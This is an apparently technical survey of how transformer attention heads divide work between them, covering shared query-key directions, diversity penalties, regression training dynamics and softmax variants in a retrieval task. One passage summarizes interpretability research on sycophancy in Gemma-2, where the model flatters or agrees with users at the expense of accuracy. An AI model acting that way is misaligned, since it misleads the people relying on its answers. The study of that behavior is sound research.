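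For eigenvalues of 0.7 and −0.3, Simplex expected one head for the positive eigenvalue and two for the negative one, but two heads are enough in total. One attends in proportion to $0.7^n$ at distance $n$, and the other in proportion to $0.7^n+(-0.3)^n$, which is positive at every distance (0.40, 0.58 and 0.32 for the first three). Subtracting the first pattern from the second leaves $(-0.3)^n$, the pattern required for B. This works only if the first head writes information about both factors, so a model would need a third head to give each factor heads of its own. If the eigenvalues were 0.3 and −0.7, the negative term would outgrow the positive one at long distances, and the model would need three heads.

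These are limits on what a layer can do, and training may not find the solution that uses the fewest heads. More heads also allow more ways to divide the sum among them. Piotrowski and colleagues note that their theory stops matching learned attention in detail when the first layer has many heads. So the data determine the sum and the minimum number of heads, but how the sum is divided depends partly on training. The division isn't necessarily a matter of chance, because the course of training also depends on choices such as the learning rate.

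*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that a stronger kind of separation would remove the ambiguity. If the input space splits into orthogonal subspaces, one for each head, and all of a head's weights lie in its own subspace, then someone who can choose inputs and observe the outputs can uniquely identify every head, apart from their order. This is possible because an input confined to one subspace makes only one head contribute. Even the separate solution in the example fails this condition, because its two heads write in different subspaces but determine their attention from the same positional information.

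Different heads probably often read from the same subspace. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) points out that an independent subspace sometimes determines attention completely, as when a layer finds the previous token from a subspace that encodes only position. All heads that attend by distance can read that subspace, even if they copy different information.

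### Shared query and key dimensions

In trained models, heads do overlap in the directions that determine their attention. Cordonnier and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, found that heads share query and key dimensions and exploited this for compression. A standard layer learns its query and key directions separately for each head. If the heads need many of the same directions, the layer can store those directions once and give each head its own list of weights:

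$$W_{QK}^h=P\,\text{diag}(m^h)\,R^\top.$$

The columns of $P$ and $R$ are the shared query and key directions, and the list $m^h$ sets how strongly head $h$ uses each of them. A layer of GPT-2 small has about 1.18 million query and key weights. If 256 shared directions were enough, it would need about 0.40 million, including the lists.

Two heads can use the same key subspace and still attend to almost entirely different tokens. Suppose each uses one key direction for how recent a token is and another for whether it is a noun. A head that adds the two scores attends to recent nouns, while one that subtracts the recency score from the noun score attends to distant nouns.

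Citing earlier measurements, *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) similarly reports that different heads' key and value projections are highly correlated and lie in overlapping subspaces, but that small differences between them remain important. A measure of overlap can miss such differences, even with random subspaces as a baseline, as in Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026). The overlap may also reflect computations spread across several heads, since *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) finds that most components of one model's query and key weights span all the heads in a layer.

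### Penalties that push heads apart

If overlap between heads is wasteful, discouraging it during training should improve a model. Li and colleagues tested this in 2018 by adding one of three penalties to the training loss of a Chinese-English translation model. The penalties discouraged heads from attending to the same positions, having similar value vectors or producing similar outputs. They applied them to the encoder's self-attention and measured translation quality in BLEU:

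| Penalty | BLEU | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.13 | – |
| Attended positions | 24.42 | 0.29 |
| Value vectors | 24.64 | 0.51 |
| Outputs | 24.78 | 0.65 |
| All three | 24.60 | 0.47 |

The output penalty helped most, and no combination did better. Applying it to the decoder as well raised the score to 24.85. The same method improved an English-German model from 27.64 to 28.51 and models with twice as many heads by 0.52 and 0.70 points. It made training about 12% slower in the Chinese-English model.

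It is less clear that the gains came from separating the heads. Li and colleagues measured disagreement between outputs by averaging the cosines over all pairs of heads, including each head paired with itself, and taking the exponential of the negative average. The penalty raised this score from 0.881 to 0.997, and they concluded that the output vectors had become almost perpendicular. But eight perpendicular vectors score only $e^{-1/8}\approx0.88$, because each has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the heads were already perpendicular on average before the penalty. A score of 0.997 means that the average cosine between different heads was about −0.14, close to the lowest value possible for eight vectors, so the penalty had pushed the heads into partly opposing directions.

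Li and colleagues compared these outputs before the output matrix, so the outputs, like the value vectors, are in each head's own arbitrary coordinates. Eight heads that do exactly the same thing in the same coordinates score 0.37. Reversing the signs of all value vectors in four of them, and of their output matrices to compensate, raises the score to its maximum of 1, although the layer computes the same function and its heads are still duplicates.

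The penalty on attended positions, which doesn't depend on a head's coordinates, helped least, though a model can lower that penalty just by spreading its attention. All three penalties improved translation, perhaps because they restrained training in some general way. The experiment provides little evidence that heads work better in separate subspaces.

Two newer approaches target individual heads or features rather than the differences between heads. Anthropic's wide replacement layers, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, favored low-rank QK and OV circuits, which makes each head simpler without requiring it to differ from the others. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, in *Superposition Without Interference?*, propose constraining a language model's features to be almost orthogonal, so that changing one feature has less effect on the others. However, the factored processes show that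 orthogonal features can still share heads.

### Orthogonal features inside one head

Features can also become orthogonal without a penalty designed to make them so. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* trained a toy model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions and recover them. Without attention, the features formed ten pairs, and the two features in each pair pointed in opposite directions. The paper then added a head that had to attend whenever one particular feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. Those two features became orthogonal to all the others, which shared the remaining eight dimensions.

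The head's QK matrix developed one strong channel for the pair. A matrix's channels are defined by its singular vectors, which are always perpendicular, so a head can give several features their own channels only if the features are nearly perpendicular too. A head did this in a larger model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, where it had to detect 20 pairs. In a smaller run with four pairs, the most important pair's channel settled after about 1,500 training steps, and the next pair's settled at around step 4,000.

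The paper explains the separation by interference: overlapping features are harder to recover from the stored vector. Its proof covers a much smaller case. There are two possible features for the query token and two for the key token, and each token contains exactly one of them. The head's QK matrix is fixed and has two channels. The first pair of features already matches the stronger channel, and only the second pair can move, with its length held at 1. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the key features. The second pair minimizes

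$$\text{attention loss}+\frac{\mu}{2}\,(y_1\cdot y_2)^2,$$

where $\mu>0$ sets the price of overlap. If some arrangement with $y_1\cdot y_2=0$ achieves the lowest possible attention loss, then every best solution has $y_1\cdot y_2=0$. The argument is short, because any solution with overlap would pay the penalty for nothing.

The theorem assumes that interference is harmful and that avoiding it does not harm attention. It describes the best solution but doesn't show that gradient descent reaches it. The toy experiments are better evidence on that point because their loss measures only the error in recovering the features, with no explicit penalty on overlap.

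The features in language models are unknown, so the paper tests an indirect prediction in these models. If a head's channels match features, only a few channels should account for its attention to any given token. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, one to four channels were typically enough to account for the attention of heads involved in completing sentences with names. This concentration in a few channels increased during training and disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the channels' directions.

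All of this concerns one head at a time. The paper also cites evidence that some singular vectors are nearly identical in several heads of a real model. Interference can therefore separate the features within each head while different heads still use the same directions.

### Compact representations and shared heads

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in a larger language model, Gemma-2. They distinguished three modes: agreement out of warmth, flattery to gain approval, and agreement to avoid conflict. They presented the model with 948 situations involving social pressure, each with a system prompt for one of the modes or a neutral prompt.

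From layer 14 onward, a linear classifier identified the modes perfectly from the model's activations, while a classifier that saw only the responses was right 57.8% of the time. The system prompts don't fully explain this, because the modes were still 96.7% separable at layer 18 when only the situation induced them.

Flattery had the most compact representation. Adding its average shift along eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behavior, compared with 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Yet only warmth had dedicated heads, while flattery and conflict avoidance shared a hub. Jain and colleagues write in their abstract that the modes rely on "distinct attention circuitry", but they report a largely shared set of heads in their detailed findings.

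This is weaker evidence than the artificial data provide because the three modes are not independent factors. They share a dominant direction for general sycophancy and differ only in weaker directions, so the heads they have in common may mostly compute what the modes share. Removing the directions for a mode also changed the output by less than 7% on the paper's scale, so the model represents the same information elsewhere too.

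A list of heads for a behavior may not be unique either. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched for circuits, meaning sets of model parts that suffice for a task, while penalizing overlap with circuits from other runs. It found that the same language model can have several structurally distinct circuits for one task. Two modes might therefore appear to share most of their heads in one analysis and fewer in another.

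## Heads that divide regression tasks between them

Several ways of dividing the work among heads can give the same output, but each training run ends in only one of them. In-context linear regression is one of the few problems in which researchers can analyze that outcome mathematically. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs, $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, that obey a hidden linear rule $y=w\cdot x$, sometimes with added noise, followed by a new input $x_q$ whose output the model has to predict. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer it from the examples without changing its weights.

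A single head can do this approximately by comparing $x_q$ with every example and averaging the outputs:

$$\hat y=\mu\sum_{l=1}^{n}p_l\,y_l,\qquad p_l=\frac{e^{\omega\,x_l\cdot x_q}}{\sum_j e^{\omega\,x_j\cdot x_q}}.$$

The attention strength $\omega$ comes from the QK circuit and sets how sharply the head favors examples that resemble the query. The output strength $\mu$ comes from the OV circuit and scales the average.

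### One head for each task

*Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed analysis of how several softmax heads learn such a problem. In its version, every example has several outputs, and each output follows its own hidden rule and depends on its own block of input coordinates. The paper calls each rule a task, and the model has to solve all the tasks at once for the same query. Every head has one attention strength and one output strength per task.

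A head that serves two tasks has to use one attention pattern for both, so it gives some examples extra weight for task 1 because they resemble the query in coordinates that matter only for task 2.

Chen and colleagues proved that training goes through three phases. During a long warm-up the loss falls slowly while each task's leading head, the one with the largest output strength for it, extends its lead. In a short emergence phase this head takes over the task and the loss drops suddenly. The weights then converge. For heads A and B and a single task, the warm-up follows

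$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\omega_A}{\omega_B}\approx c_1(\mu_A-\mu_B),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\mu_A}{\mu_B}\approx c_2(\omega_A-\omega_B),$$

with positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. If A writes more, its attention sharpens faster, and sharper attention makes its output grow faster. Interference between heads also slows their growth, because heads that average the same examples pick up the same random errors. Early in training, this effect is almost equal for all heads and cancels out of the comparison.

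### Two tasks and two heads

Suppose each task uses 10 input coordinates, the prompt has 100 noiseless examples, and each head starts with a small lead on a different task. The starting values below are illustrative, but the final values follow from Chen and colleagues' formulas.

| | Attention, task 1 | Output, task 1 | Attention, task 2 | Output, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, start | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
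| Head B, start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Head A, end | 0.32 | 2.49 | about 0.01 | about 0 |
| Head B, end | about 0.01 | about 0 | 0.32 | 2.49 |

At the start of training, both heads spread their attention almost evenly over the examples and output almost nothing. As they separate, A's attention becomes sensitive to similarity in task 1's coordinates and B's to similarity in task 2's. B's output for task 1 then adds mostly error, so training shrinks it toward zero. By the end, each head performs its task as well as a single head trained on that task alone.

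The remaining loss with two heads is about 0.21, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The best single head serving both tasks would reach only 0.35. With 1,000 examples, the losses are 0.026 for two heads and 0.052 for one, so the single head's loss approaches twice that of two heads for long prompts.

A third head would end up idle if it did not have the largest initial output strength for either task. Its output strengths would fall to almost zero, and its attention would stay nearly even. This idle head is harmless here, but spare heads add noise in the retrieval task of *Specialization of softmax attention heads*. If the third head instead had the largest initial output strength for task 2, it would handle that task and head B would be idle.

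The proof requires at least as many heads as tasks and a specific initialization. The initial weights must be small and already aligned with the tasks' coordinates, and each head's keys must match its queries. All attention strengths must start equal, and each task must have one leading head, whose output strength for that task is clearly the largest. The final formulas also describe heads that serve one task each, so different tasks need different leading heads. With two heads and independent random output strengths, the same head would lead on both tasks half the time. Chen and colleagues plot a simulation with three heads and three tasks, in which the initialization gives each task a different leading head.

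The optimality result also covers only arrangements in which every pair of heads is equally similar. Among these, with equal tasks and as many heads as tasks, the trained model's loss is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. In the example, the lower bound is 0.17 and the trained model reaches 0.21. For many heads and long prompts, the ratio between the two approaches $e\approx2.7$, so an arrangement other than one head per task might do considerably better.

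### Learning one direction at a time

The model can also learn some tasks sooner than others. In Chen and colleagues' noiseless case, a task whose rule has half the variance takes twice as long to emerge. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, derived an order in which tasks are learned without assuming that the weights were aligned with the data beforehand. To do so, they removed the softmax, so attention weights can be negative and need not add up to one.

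They gave the model a single regression task, with inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. These directions are the eigenvectors of the input covariance, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance along its eigenvector. In the simplest version, head $h$ has one key direction $k_h$, one query direction $q_h$ and one value weight $v_h$. The model predicts

$$\hat y=\sum_h v_h\,(\beta\cdot k_h)(q_h\cdot x_q),\qquad \beta=\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^n y_l x_l.$$

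From small initial weights, one head at a time grows and aligns its keys and queries with the strongest direction that the model has not yet learned. Between these steps the weights linger near a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the loss could still fall in some directions. The loss therefore stays on a plateau until the next head grows, and then drops abruptly. Zhang and colleagues call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. In one of their experiments, the inputs had four dimensions with eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each prompt had 31 examples. Their formulas give:

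| Directions learned | Loss on the plateau | Next eigenvalue | Time to learn it, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.14 | – | – |

The time grows as $1/\lambda^2$, so the later plateaus last longer. Six runs from different random weights all passed through the same plateaus. With $D$ input dimensions, training could stall on $2^D$ sets of directions, but a model that starts with small weights visits only $D+1$ of them.

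The heads also compete to learn each direction. While a head is small, its value weight grows at a rate proportional to $\lambda^2v^2$, so a head twice as large grows four times as fast. Once one head has learned a direction, little error remains along it, so the other heads receive little gradient to learn it.

### How the parameters affect the division

Many theoretical studies train the product of a head's key and query matrices as a single matrix. Zhang and colleagues found that this changes training, giving the loss one plateau and one abrupt drop. Their equations also imply that the heads do not specialize. Each head's merged matrix changes by its value weight times a matrix that is the same for all heads, so with small initial weights, all heads end up with multiples of nearly the same matrix. The model with separate keys and queries eventually makes the same predictions if it has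 enough heads, so the data and the final function do not by themselves determine whether heads divide the work.

The loss has fewer long plateaus when the heads are wider. With eight input dimensions and heads of width 1, the loss had eight plateaus before reaching its final value. With heads of width 2 it had four long plateaus, and with width 4 it had two. All the key-query pairs in a head share one value weight, and once that weight has grown for the first direction, the other pairs learn their directions much faster. A wide head therefore learns several directions in quick succession, and these may have nothing in common except that their eigenvalues are adjacent in rank.

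Larger initial weights shorten the plateaus, and the loss fell smoothly with the largest weights that Zhang and colleagues tried. The optimizer can also change the order of learning. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyzes the same model under a simplified version of Muon, an optimizer that makes its updates about equally strong in all directions, and finds that all heads learn at the same time.

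Heads may also start by learning the same feature, even when the model learns features in sequence. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), three heads had to learn to attend to three positions of unequal importance. All three first shifted their attention toward the most important position, and they separated later to learn the other two in order. A head's attention early in training can therefore be a poor predictor of its eventual role.

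### Positive and negative heads

Chen and colleagues' initialization rules out a useful division of labor in which one head is positive and another negative. Their keys and queries start equal and stay equal, so every attention strength is a square and cannot become negative. The same holds for the output strengths. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained softmax heads from ordinary random weights on a single task with five input dimensions and 40 examples. When they used two heads, one reached an attention strength of about 0.13 and an output strength of about 3.5, while the other reached about −0.13 and −3.5.

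The positive head gives slightly more weight to examples that resemble the query, and the negative head to examples that point the opposite way. The layer subtracts the second average from the first, which removes what the two have in common and leaves the part that depends on the query. A lone head must attend more sharply to extract the same signal, with a strength of about 0.52 in He and colleagues' experiment. It therefore averages over fewer examples and picks up more random error. Their approximate loss formula puts the error beyond unavoidable noise at about 0.27 for one head and 0.12 for two, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

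Chen and colleagues' bound allows this kind of improvement. The two heads have different roles, but they don't handle different tasks or features, and neither head's output is a good prediction on its own.

More heads did not improve the predictions. In one four-head model, head 2 was positive, heads 1 and 3 shared the negative role, and head 4 was idle. The output strengths of heads 1 and 3 added up to about that of the single negative head in the two-head model. According to the theory, training determines the total output strength of each group but not how the heads within a group share it. Idle heads appeared in only some runs.

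Under this kind of initialization, a third head might therefore share a role instead of being idle. He and colleagues also trained models on several tasks. When there were more heads than tasks, the heads developed separate patterns for the tasks. When there were more tasks than heads, but fewer than twice as many, single heads encoded several tasks at once, which He and colleagues call superposition.

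### When one head takes several roles

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, calculated how chance divides features among heads in a simpler model with three heads and three features. The model does ordinary regression, with no examples in the prompt. Its loss depends only on the sum of the heads' coefficients for each feature, but when training starts from small random weights, each feature ends up almost entirely in one head. Each head is equally likely to get a given feature, independently of where the other features go.

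The number of heads in use is therefore random as well. The three features go to three different heads with probability 2/9, to exactly two heads with probability 2/3, and to a single head with probability 1/9. So most runs produce a head that handles two or more features, even though there are enough heads for each feature to have its own.

This happens because sharing a head has no drawback in Nguyen and colleagues' model. Each feature has its own query, and the weight matrices are diagonal, so a head can process one feature without affecting how it treats another. In Chen and colleagues' model, sharing a head between two tasks makes both predictions worse. The equations also suggest that training somewhat discourages sharing, because once a head attends sharply for one task, its output for another contains more random error than an unspecialized head's. Their theorem doesn't establish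 whether this effect would be strong enough to move a task to another head when one head leads on both.

The effect of removing a head can depend on which features it handles. Nguyen and colleagues set up two tasks, one that should ignore a particular feature and one that should use it. Training finds a compromise that leaves both tasks with the same error. With probability 4/9, that feature ends up in a head that handles neither of the other two features. Removing that head makes predictions perfect on the task that should ignore the feature and quadruples the error on the task that should use it. In a language model, SmolLM3-3B, they found a set of at most three heads whose removal raised arithmetic accuracy from 70.4% to 83.5% on new problems. They do not claim that the same mechanism explains this gain.

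In these models, the data largely determine which features or tasks the model must learn and, with small initial weights and gradient descent, the order in which it learns them. Initialization determines which head takes each role and, if a head can take several roles with little drawback, how many it takes. The proofs cover a single layer and average over unlimited data, and each simplifies the attention or its starting weights.

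The pattern still appears when some of these assumptions are relaxed. The positive and negative heads that He and colleagues found emerged from default initialization with a standard optimizer, and Zhang and colleagues saw several separate drops in the loss after they restored the softmax. For realistic transformers, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) considers the link between head specialization and saddle-to-saddle dynamics not yet fully established. It also points out that many heads changing gradually can together produce a sudden drop in loss, so the drop alone does not show that a new head has taken on a role.

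## How identical heads become different in a solvable retrieval task

In the regression models, one head could take over a task because it started with the largest output strength. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* analyzes a layer that averages its heads' outputs with fixed, equal weights, so no head can gain influence this way. The heads can differ only in where they attend, but they still take on different roles during training. The model is simple enough that one can calculate when this happens and what the roles are.

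### One informative token among noise

*Attention layers provably solve single-location regression* (2024) introduced the task. The correct output depends on only one input token, whose position changes from sequence to sequence. In one version from *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025), the relevant token carries a faint signal in a hidden direction that the model has to learn and that is the same in every sequence. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* extends this to several directions, or features.

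Each sequence has $L$ tokens, and each token is a vector of $D$ random numbers with variance 1. The relevant token also contains the signal

$$\theta_1k_1^*+\dots+\theta_Fk_F^*.$$

The features $k_f^*$ are fixed, nearly perpendicular vectors of length about 1, while the weights $\theta_f$ can vary between sequences. In one simulation with $D=10{,}000$, the signal has length 2 and the noise in each token has length about 100.

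Head $h$ scores each token by its dot product with a single key vector $k_h$, applies softmax, and averages the tokens with the resulting weights. So its QK circuit consists of one direction, and its OV circuit copies tokens unchanged.

The model has to output the relevant token itself. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the squared error per dimension depends only on $\bar a_\ell$, the attention to token $\ell$ averaged over the heads:

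$$\text{loss}=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[(1-\bar a_{\text{relevant}})^2+\sum_{\text{other }\ell}\bar a_\ell^{\,2}\Bigr].$$

For five tokens and even attention, the loss is $0.8^2+4\times0.2^2=0.8$.

Two sets of numbers describe the state of training:

$$m_{hf}=k_h\cdot k_f^*,\qquad q_{hh'}=k_h\cdot k_{h'}.$$

The head-feature overlap $m_{hf}$ measures how strongly head $h$ responds to feature $f$. The head-head overlap $q_{hh'}$ measures how similar the key vectors of heads $h$ and $h'$ are, and $q_{hh}$ is the squared length of head $h$'s key vector. Two heads and two features give only seven overlaps, compared with 20,000 weights when $D=10{,}000$. For large $D$, these overlaps are enough to predict the whole course of training, and the predictions match simulations closely.

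### Moving together, then apart

The simplest case has two features, with strengths $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. The weight $\theta_1=\sqrt{\nu_1}$ is constant, while $\theta_2$ is $+\sqrt{\nu_2}$ or $-\sqrt{\nu_2}$ with equal probability.

At the start, all head-feature overlaps are close to zero, typically about $1/\sqrt D$. The gradient then points every head toward the average signal. The flipping feature averages to zero, so all heads move toward the constant feature together. The time this takes, measured as the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, does not depend on $D$.

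The heads separate later, after a time of order $\log D$. With two heads, one turns toward $k_1^*+k_2^*$ and the other toward $k_1^*-k_2^*$, so one head matches the signal whichever sign the flipping feature has. In a simulation with $D=10{,}000$ and ten tokens, the heads began to learn the constant feature around time 1 and separated around time 10.

### Why a small difference grows

The delay follows from the permutation symmetry of the heads. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the two heads' overlaps with the flipping feature, and suppose the heads agree in everything else. Write their sum and difference as

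$$s=u_1+u_2,\qquad d=u_1-u_2.$$

Swapping the heads changes $d$ to $-d$ but leaves the loss $\mathcal L$ unchanged. The gradient of $\mathcal L$ with respect to $d$ is therefore zero at $d=0$, so a difference that starts at exactly zero stays zero.

For a small difference, the two heads' gradients differ in proportion to $d$. Subtracting one head's equation of motion from the other's gives

$$\frac{dd}{dt}=c\,d,\qquad c=\frac{\partial^2\mathcal L}{\partial u_1\,\partial u_2}-\frac{\partial^2\mathcal L}{\partial u_1^2},$$

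with the solution $d(t)=d_0e^{ct}$. If $c$ is positive, the symmetric state is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its tip. The difference reaches a size of about 1 after

$$t\approx\frac1c\log\frac1{d_0}.$$

With $d_0=1/\sqrt D$, the wait is $4.6/c$ for $D=10^4$ and $9.2/c$ for $D=10^8$. A ten-thousandfold increase in dimension only doubles it.

Chance has little effect on the separation time. At $D=10^4$, doubling the starting difference shortens it by $0.7/c$, or about 15%. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* conjectures that the separation time, divided by $\log(\sqrt D/\eta)$, becomes the same for every run as $D$ grows, where $\eta$ sets the size of the initial key vectors. Simulations with 100 runs per setting support this. Chance does determine which head responds to which sign of the feature, because that depends on the sign of $d_0$, which is equally likely to be positive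 or negative.

Random batches, like the initial weights, can create a difference between two heads, unless the heads are exact copies. Two heads can have equal overlaps with every feature and still have different key vectors, since nearly all of a random key vector lies outside the feature directions. The same batch then moves the two heads differently and can produce a small $d$ even if there was none before.

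### Why separating lowers the loss

Whether $c$ is positive depends on the curvature of softmax. Suppose five tokens all have a score of zero, so each gets a weight of 0.2. Raising the relevant token's score to 1 increases its weight to 0.405, while lowering the score to −1 reduces it to 0.084, so the gain is larger than the loss. If one head leans toward the flipping feature and the other leans away by the same amount, the relevant token gets an average weight of 0.244, whatever the feature's sign. If the weights changed linearly with the scores, the two changes would cancel and the heads would not tend to separate.

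When the mean signal and the initial key vectors are small, the expansion of the loss in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* gives an explicit growth rate for a feature of strength $\nu$ and $H$ softmax heads:

$$c=\frac{2\nu\,(L-1)(L-2)}{H\,L^3}.$$

For five tokens, two heads and $\nu=8$, the rate is about 0.77, so the heads would separate at around time 6 for $D=10^4$. The rate falls with more heads because each contributes a smaller share of the output. It is zero for two tokens, where each token starts with a weight of one half and the gain and loss are equal.

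The sum $s$ grows more slowly than the difference, if it grows at all. When both heads respond to the feature in the same direction, they help when it has one sign and hurt when it has the other, and the squared error penalizes this unevenness. The heads can use a zero-mean feature fastest by responding to it in opposite directions.

### Mixtures instead of one feature per head

If every feature has a mean of zero, there is no common direction to learn first, and all progress requires the heads to separate. The heads learn the strongest feature first, in the same saddle-to-saddle pattern as in linear-attention regression. The split over a feature initially grows at a rate proportional to the feature's strength $\nu$, so it grows four times as fast for a feature of strength 8 as for one of strength 2.

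In linear-attention regression, each narrow head took one direction. Here each softmax head learns a mixture of all the features. Four heads and two features end up in this arrangement:

| | Strong feature | Weak feature |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | + | + |
| Head B | + | − |
| Head C | − | + |
| Head D | − | − |

With $F$ features there are $2^F$ such combinations, and a simulation with three features and eight heads produced mixtures of this kind.

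The expansion of the loss explains how they arise. For each feature, the fastest-growing pattern across heads is one whose overlaps add up to zero, so the heads tend to split evenly over that feature. After the heads split over the strong feature, they tend to split orthogonally over the weak one, dividing each existing group instead of repeating the first division. No step reserves a head for one feature, and all four heads in the table are polysemantic even though the layer has twice as many heads as features.

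Chance can make the first split uneven, with, for example, five of eight heads starting toward one sign and three toward the other. Suppose every head that matches the sign puts all its weight on the relevant token and every other head puts none there. The squared shortfall on that token then averages 0.266 for a five-to-three split and 0.25 for an even one, so moving one head across would lower the loss. In simulations, the extra heads did switch signs later in training, and the final split was even. The number of heads in each role therefore depends much less on the starting weights here than in Nguyen and colleagues' model, where a feature stayed in the head that first acquired it.

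### Heads that cannot switch off

Softmax heads have to attend somewhere, and this layer counts every head equally, so a head that matches no token always adds noise.

For standard softmax, this limits the layer's accuracy. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* proves that the loss cannot approach zero if the signal and its exact reverse both occur with appreciable probability, because a head that matches the signal must fail on the reverse. Giving each head its own learned output weight does not remove the limit, because these weights are the same for every sequence.

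Two alternative forms of attention allow heads to switch off. Softmax-1 adds a constant to the denominator, so a head's weights can sum to less than 1:

$$a_{h\ell}=\frac{v\,e^{\chi_{h\ell}}}{e^{b_h}+\sum_{\ell'}e^{\chi_{h\ell'}}}.$$

Here $\chi_{h\ell}$ is the score that head $h$ gives to token $\ell$, and $b_h$ is a learned threshold. If all of a head's scores are far below the threshold, its output nearly vanishes. The scale $v$, shared by all heads, compensates for the heads that are off.

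Bayes-softmax divides every head's exponentials by the same total, taken over all heads and tokens. The average attention is then

$$\bar a_\ell=\frac{\sum_h e^{\chi_{h\ell}+b_h}}{\sum_{h'}\sum_{\ell'}e^{\chi_{h'\ell'}+b_{h'}}}.$$

A head with low scores contributes little as soon as another head has found a strong match.

An example with two opposite heads and five tokens shows the difference. Suppose the matching head scores the relevant token 10, the opposite head scores it −10, and both score every noise token 0. For softmax-1, suppose the threshold is 5 and the scale is 2.

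| | Weight on relevant token | Weight on each noise token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| Softmax-1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |
| Bayes-softmax | 0.9996 | 0.0001 | below 0.000001 |

Multiplying the softmax output by 1.6 would reduce its loss to 0.20, but no fixed factor can do better, because the factor also amplifies the noise.

In the trained models, softmax-1's advantage over softmax depended on the data. The two performed about equally well when one feature was constant and the other flipped, because all heads could then align partly with the signal. When the signal could point in any direction, the gap grew with signal strength, and softmax's error leveled off.

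### One head for each possible signal

Bayes-softmax gets its name from the best possible estimate. Given the features and the distribution of $\theta$, one can use Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each token is the relevant one. If $\theta$ can take only $H$ values, a Bayes-softmax layer with $H$ heads computes exactly these probabilities. Each head uses one possible signal as its key vector and has the bias

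$$b_h=\log P(\theta^h)-\tfrac12\lVert\theta^h\rVert^2.$$

(The paper prints a product in place of this difference, but the difference is what follows from its formula for the best estimate.)

The data therefore determine both how many heads are needed and what each should respond to. In simulations with a finite number of possible signals, the trained layer's error fell to the theoretical minimum once it had at least as many heads as signals. For a continuous range of signals, additional heads kept reducing the error, but with four features, five heads were already close to the minimum.

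Each head trained with Bayes-softmax also tended to learn a single feature with one sign, instead of a mixture. This is plausibly because a standard softmax head has to attend somewhere in every sequence, so it benefits from responding to every feature, whereas a Bayes-softmax head can leave most sequences to other heads.

A test with MNIST handwritten digits showed the same contrast. Each sequence consisted of five patches of random noise, one of which also contained a faint digit. The digit images had 784 pixels each, and the average image was subtracted to remove any common signal. The key vectors of the ten trained heads can be viewed as images. Each softmax head had learned a blend of several digits, while the Bayes-softmax heads showed clearly distinct digits. Softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax also had lower errors than softmax. The way a layer normalizes attention can therefore determine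 whether its heads are polysemantic, even when the data is the same.

The spare heads also behaved much as in the pruning studies of language models. Removing about four heads from layers with eight heads trained on four features did little harm and left roughly one head per feature. Removing more hurt softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax more than standard softmax, and the damage varied more between runs. This fits with heads being more specialized under softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax, since the remaining heads cannot replace the missing ones.

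### Varying the amount of data

All of this assumes a fresh sequence at every training step. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, used the same task with standard softmax heads but gave the model a fixed dataset of $N$ sequences. They asked which weights minimize

$$\sum_{\mu=1}^{N}\text{error}_\mu+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_h\lVert k_h\rVert^2,$$

where the second term is a penalty on long key vectors and $\lambda$ is the strength of this regularization. Here $\text{error}_\mu$ is half the squared error per dimension on sequence $\mu$, and the key vectors are larger by a factor of $\sqrt D$ than before, with scores and overlaps rescaled to compensate. The result depends on the number of sequences per dimension, $\alpha=N/D$.

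For two heads, one constant feature and one flipping feature, the best solution can be in one of three phases:

| Phase | Overlaps with constant feature | Overlaps with flipping feature | Distance between key vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | equal | both zero | zero |
| Differentiated | equal | both zero | above zero |
| Specialized | equal | opposite | above zero |

With little data, the two heads are identical and use only the constant feature. With enough regularization, they stay identical until $\alpha$ reaches a critical value. Their overlaps with the flipping feature then grow continuously from zero in opposite directions, and the test error has a kink at that critical value. Catteau and colleagues trained layers with $D=2{,}000$ from ten random starts, and the overlaps and errors matched the theory.

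With weak regularization, the differentiated phase comes in between. The key vectors move apart, but only in directions unrelated to either feature. In a finite dataset, some random directions pick out the relevant tokens better than chance, and two different heads can use more of these coincidences than two identical heads can. The training error falls even though the model has not learned the flipping feature.

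The two heads have differentiated without specializing. Their key vectors differ, so they attend differently on new sequences as well as on the training data. A researcher who measured only how much their attention patterns differ would conclude that they had divided the work. The overlaps with the features show that they have not, but outside a toy model the features are usually unknown. A practical check would be to test whether the difference between the heads improves predictions on new data.

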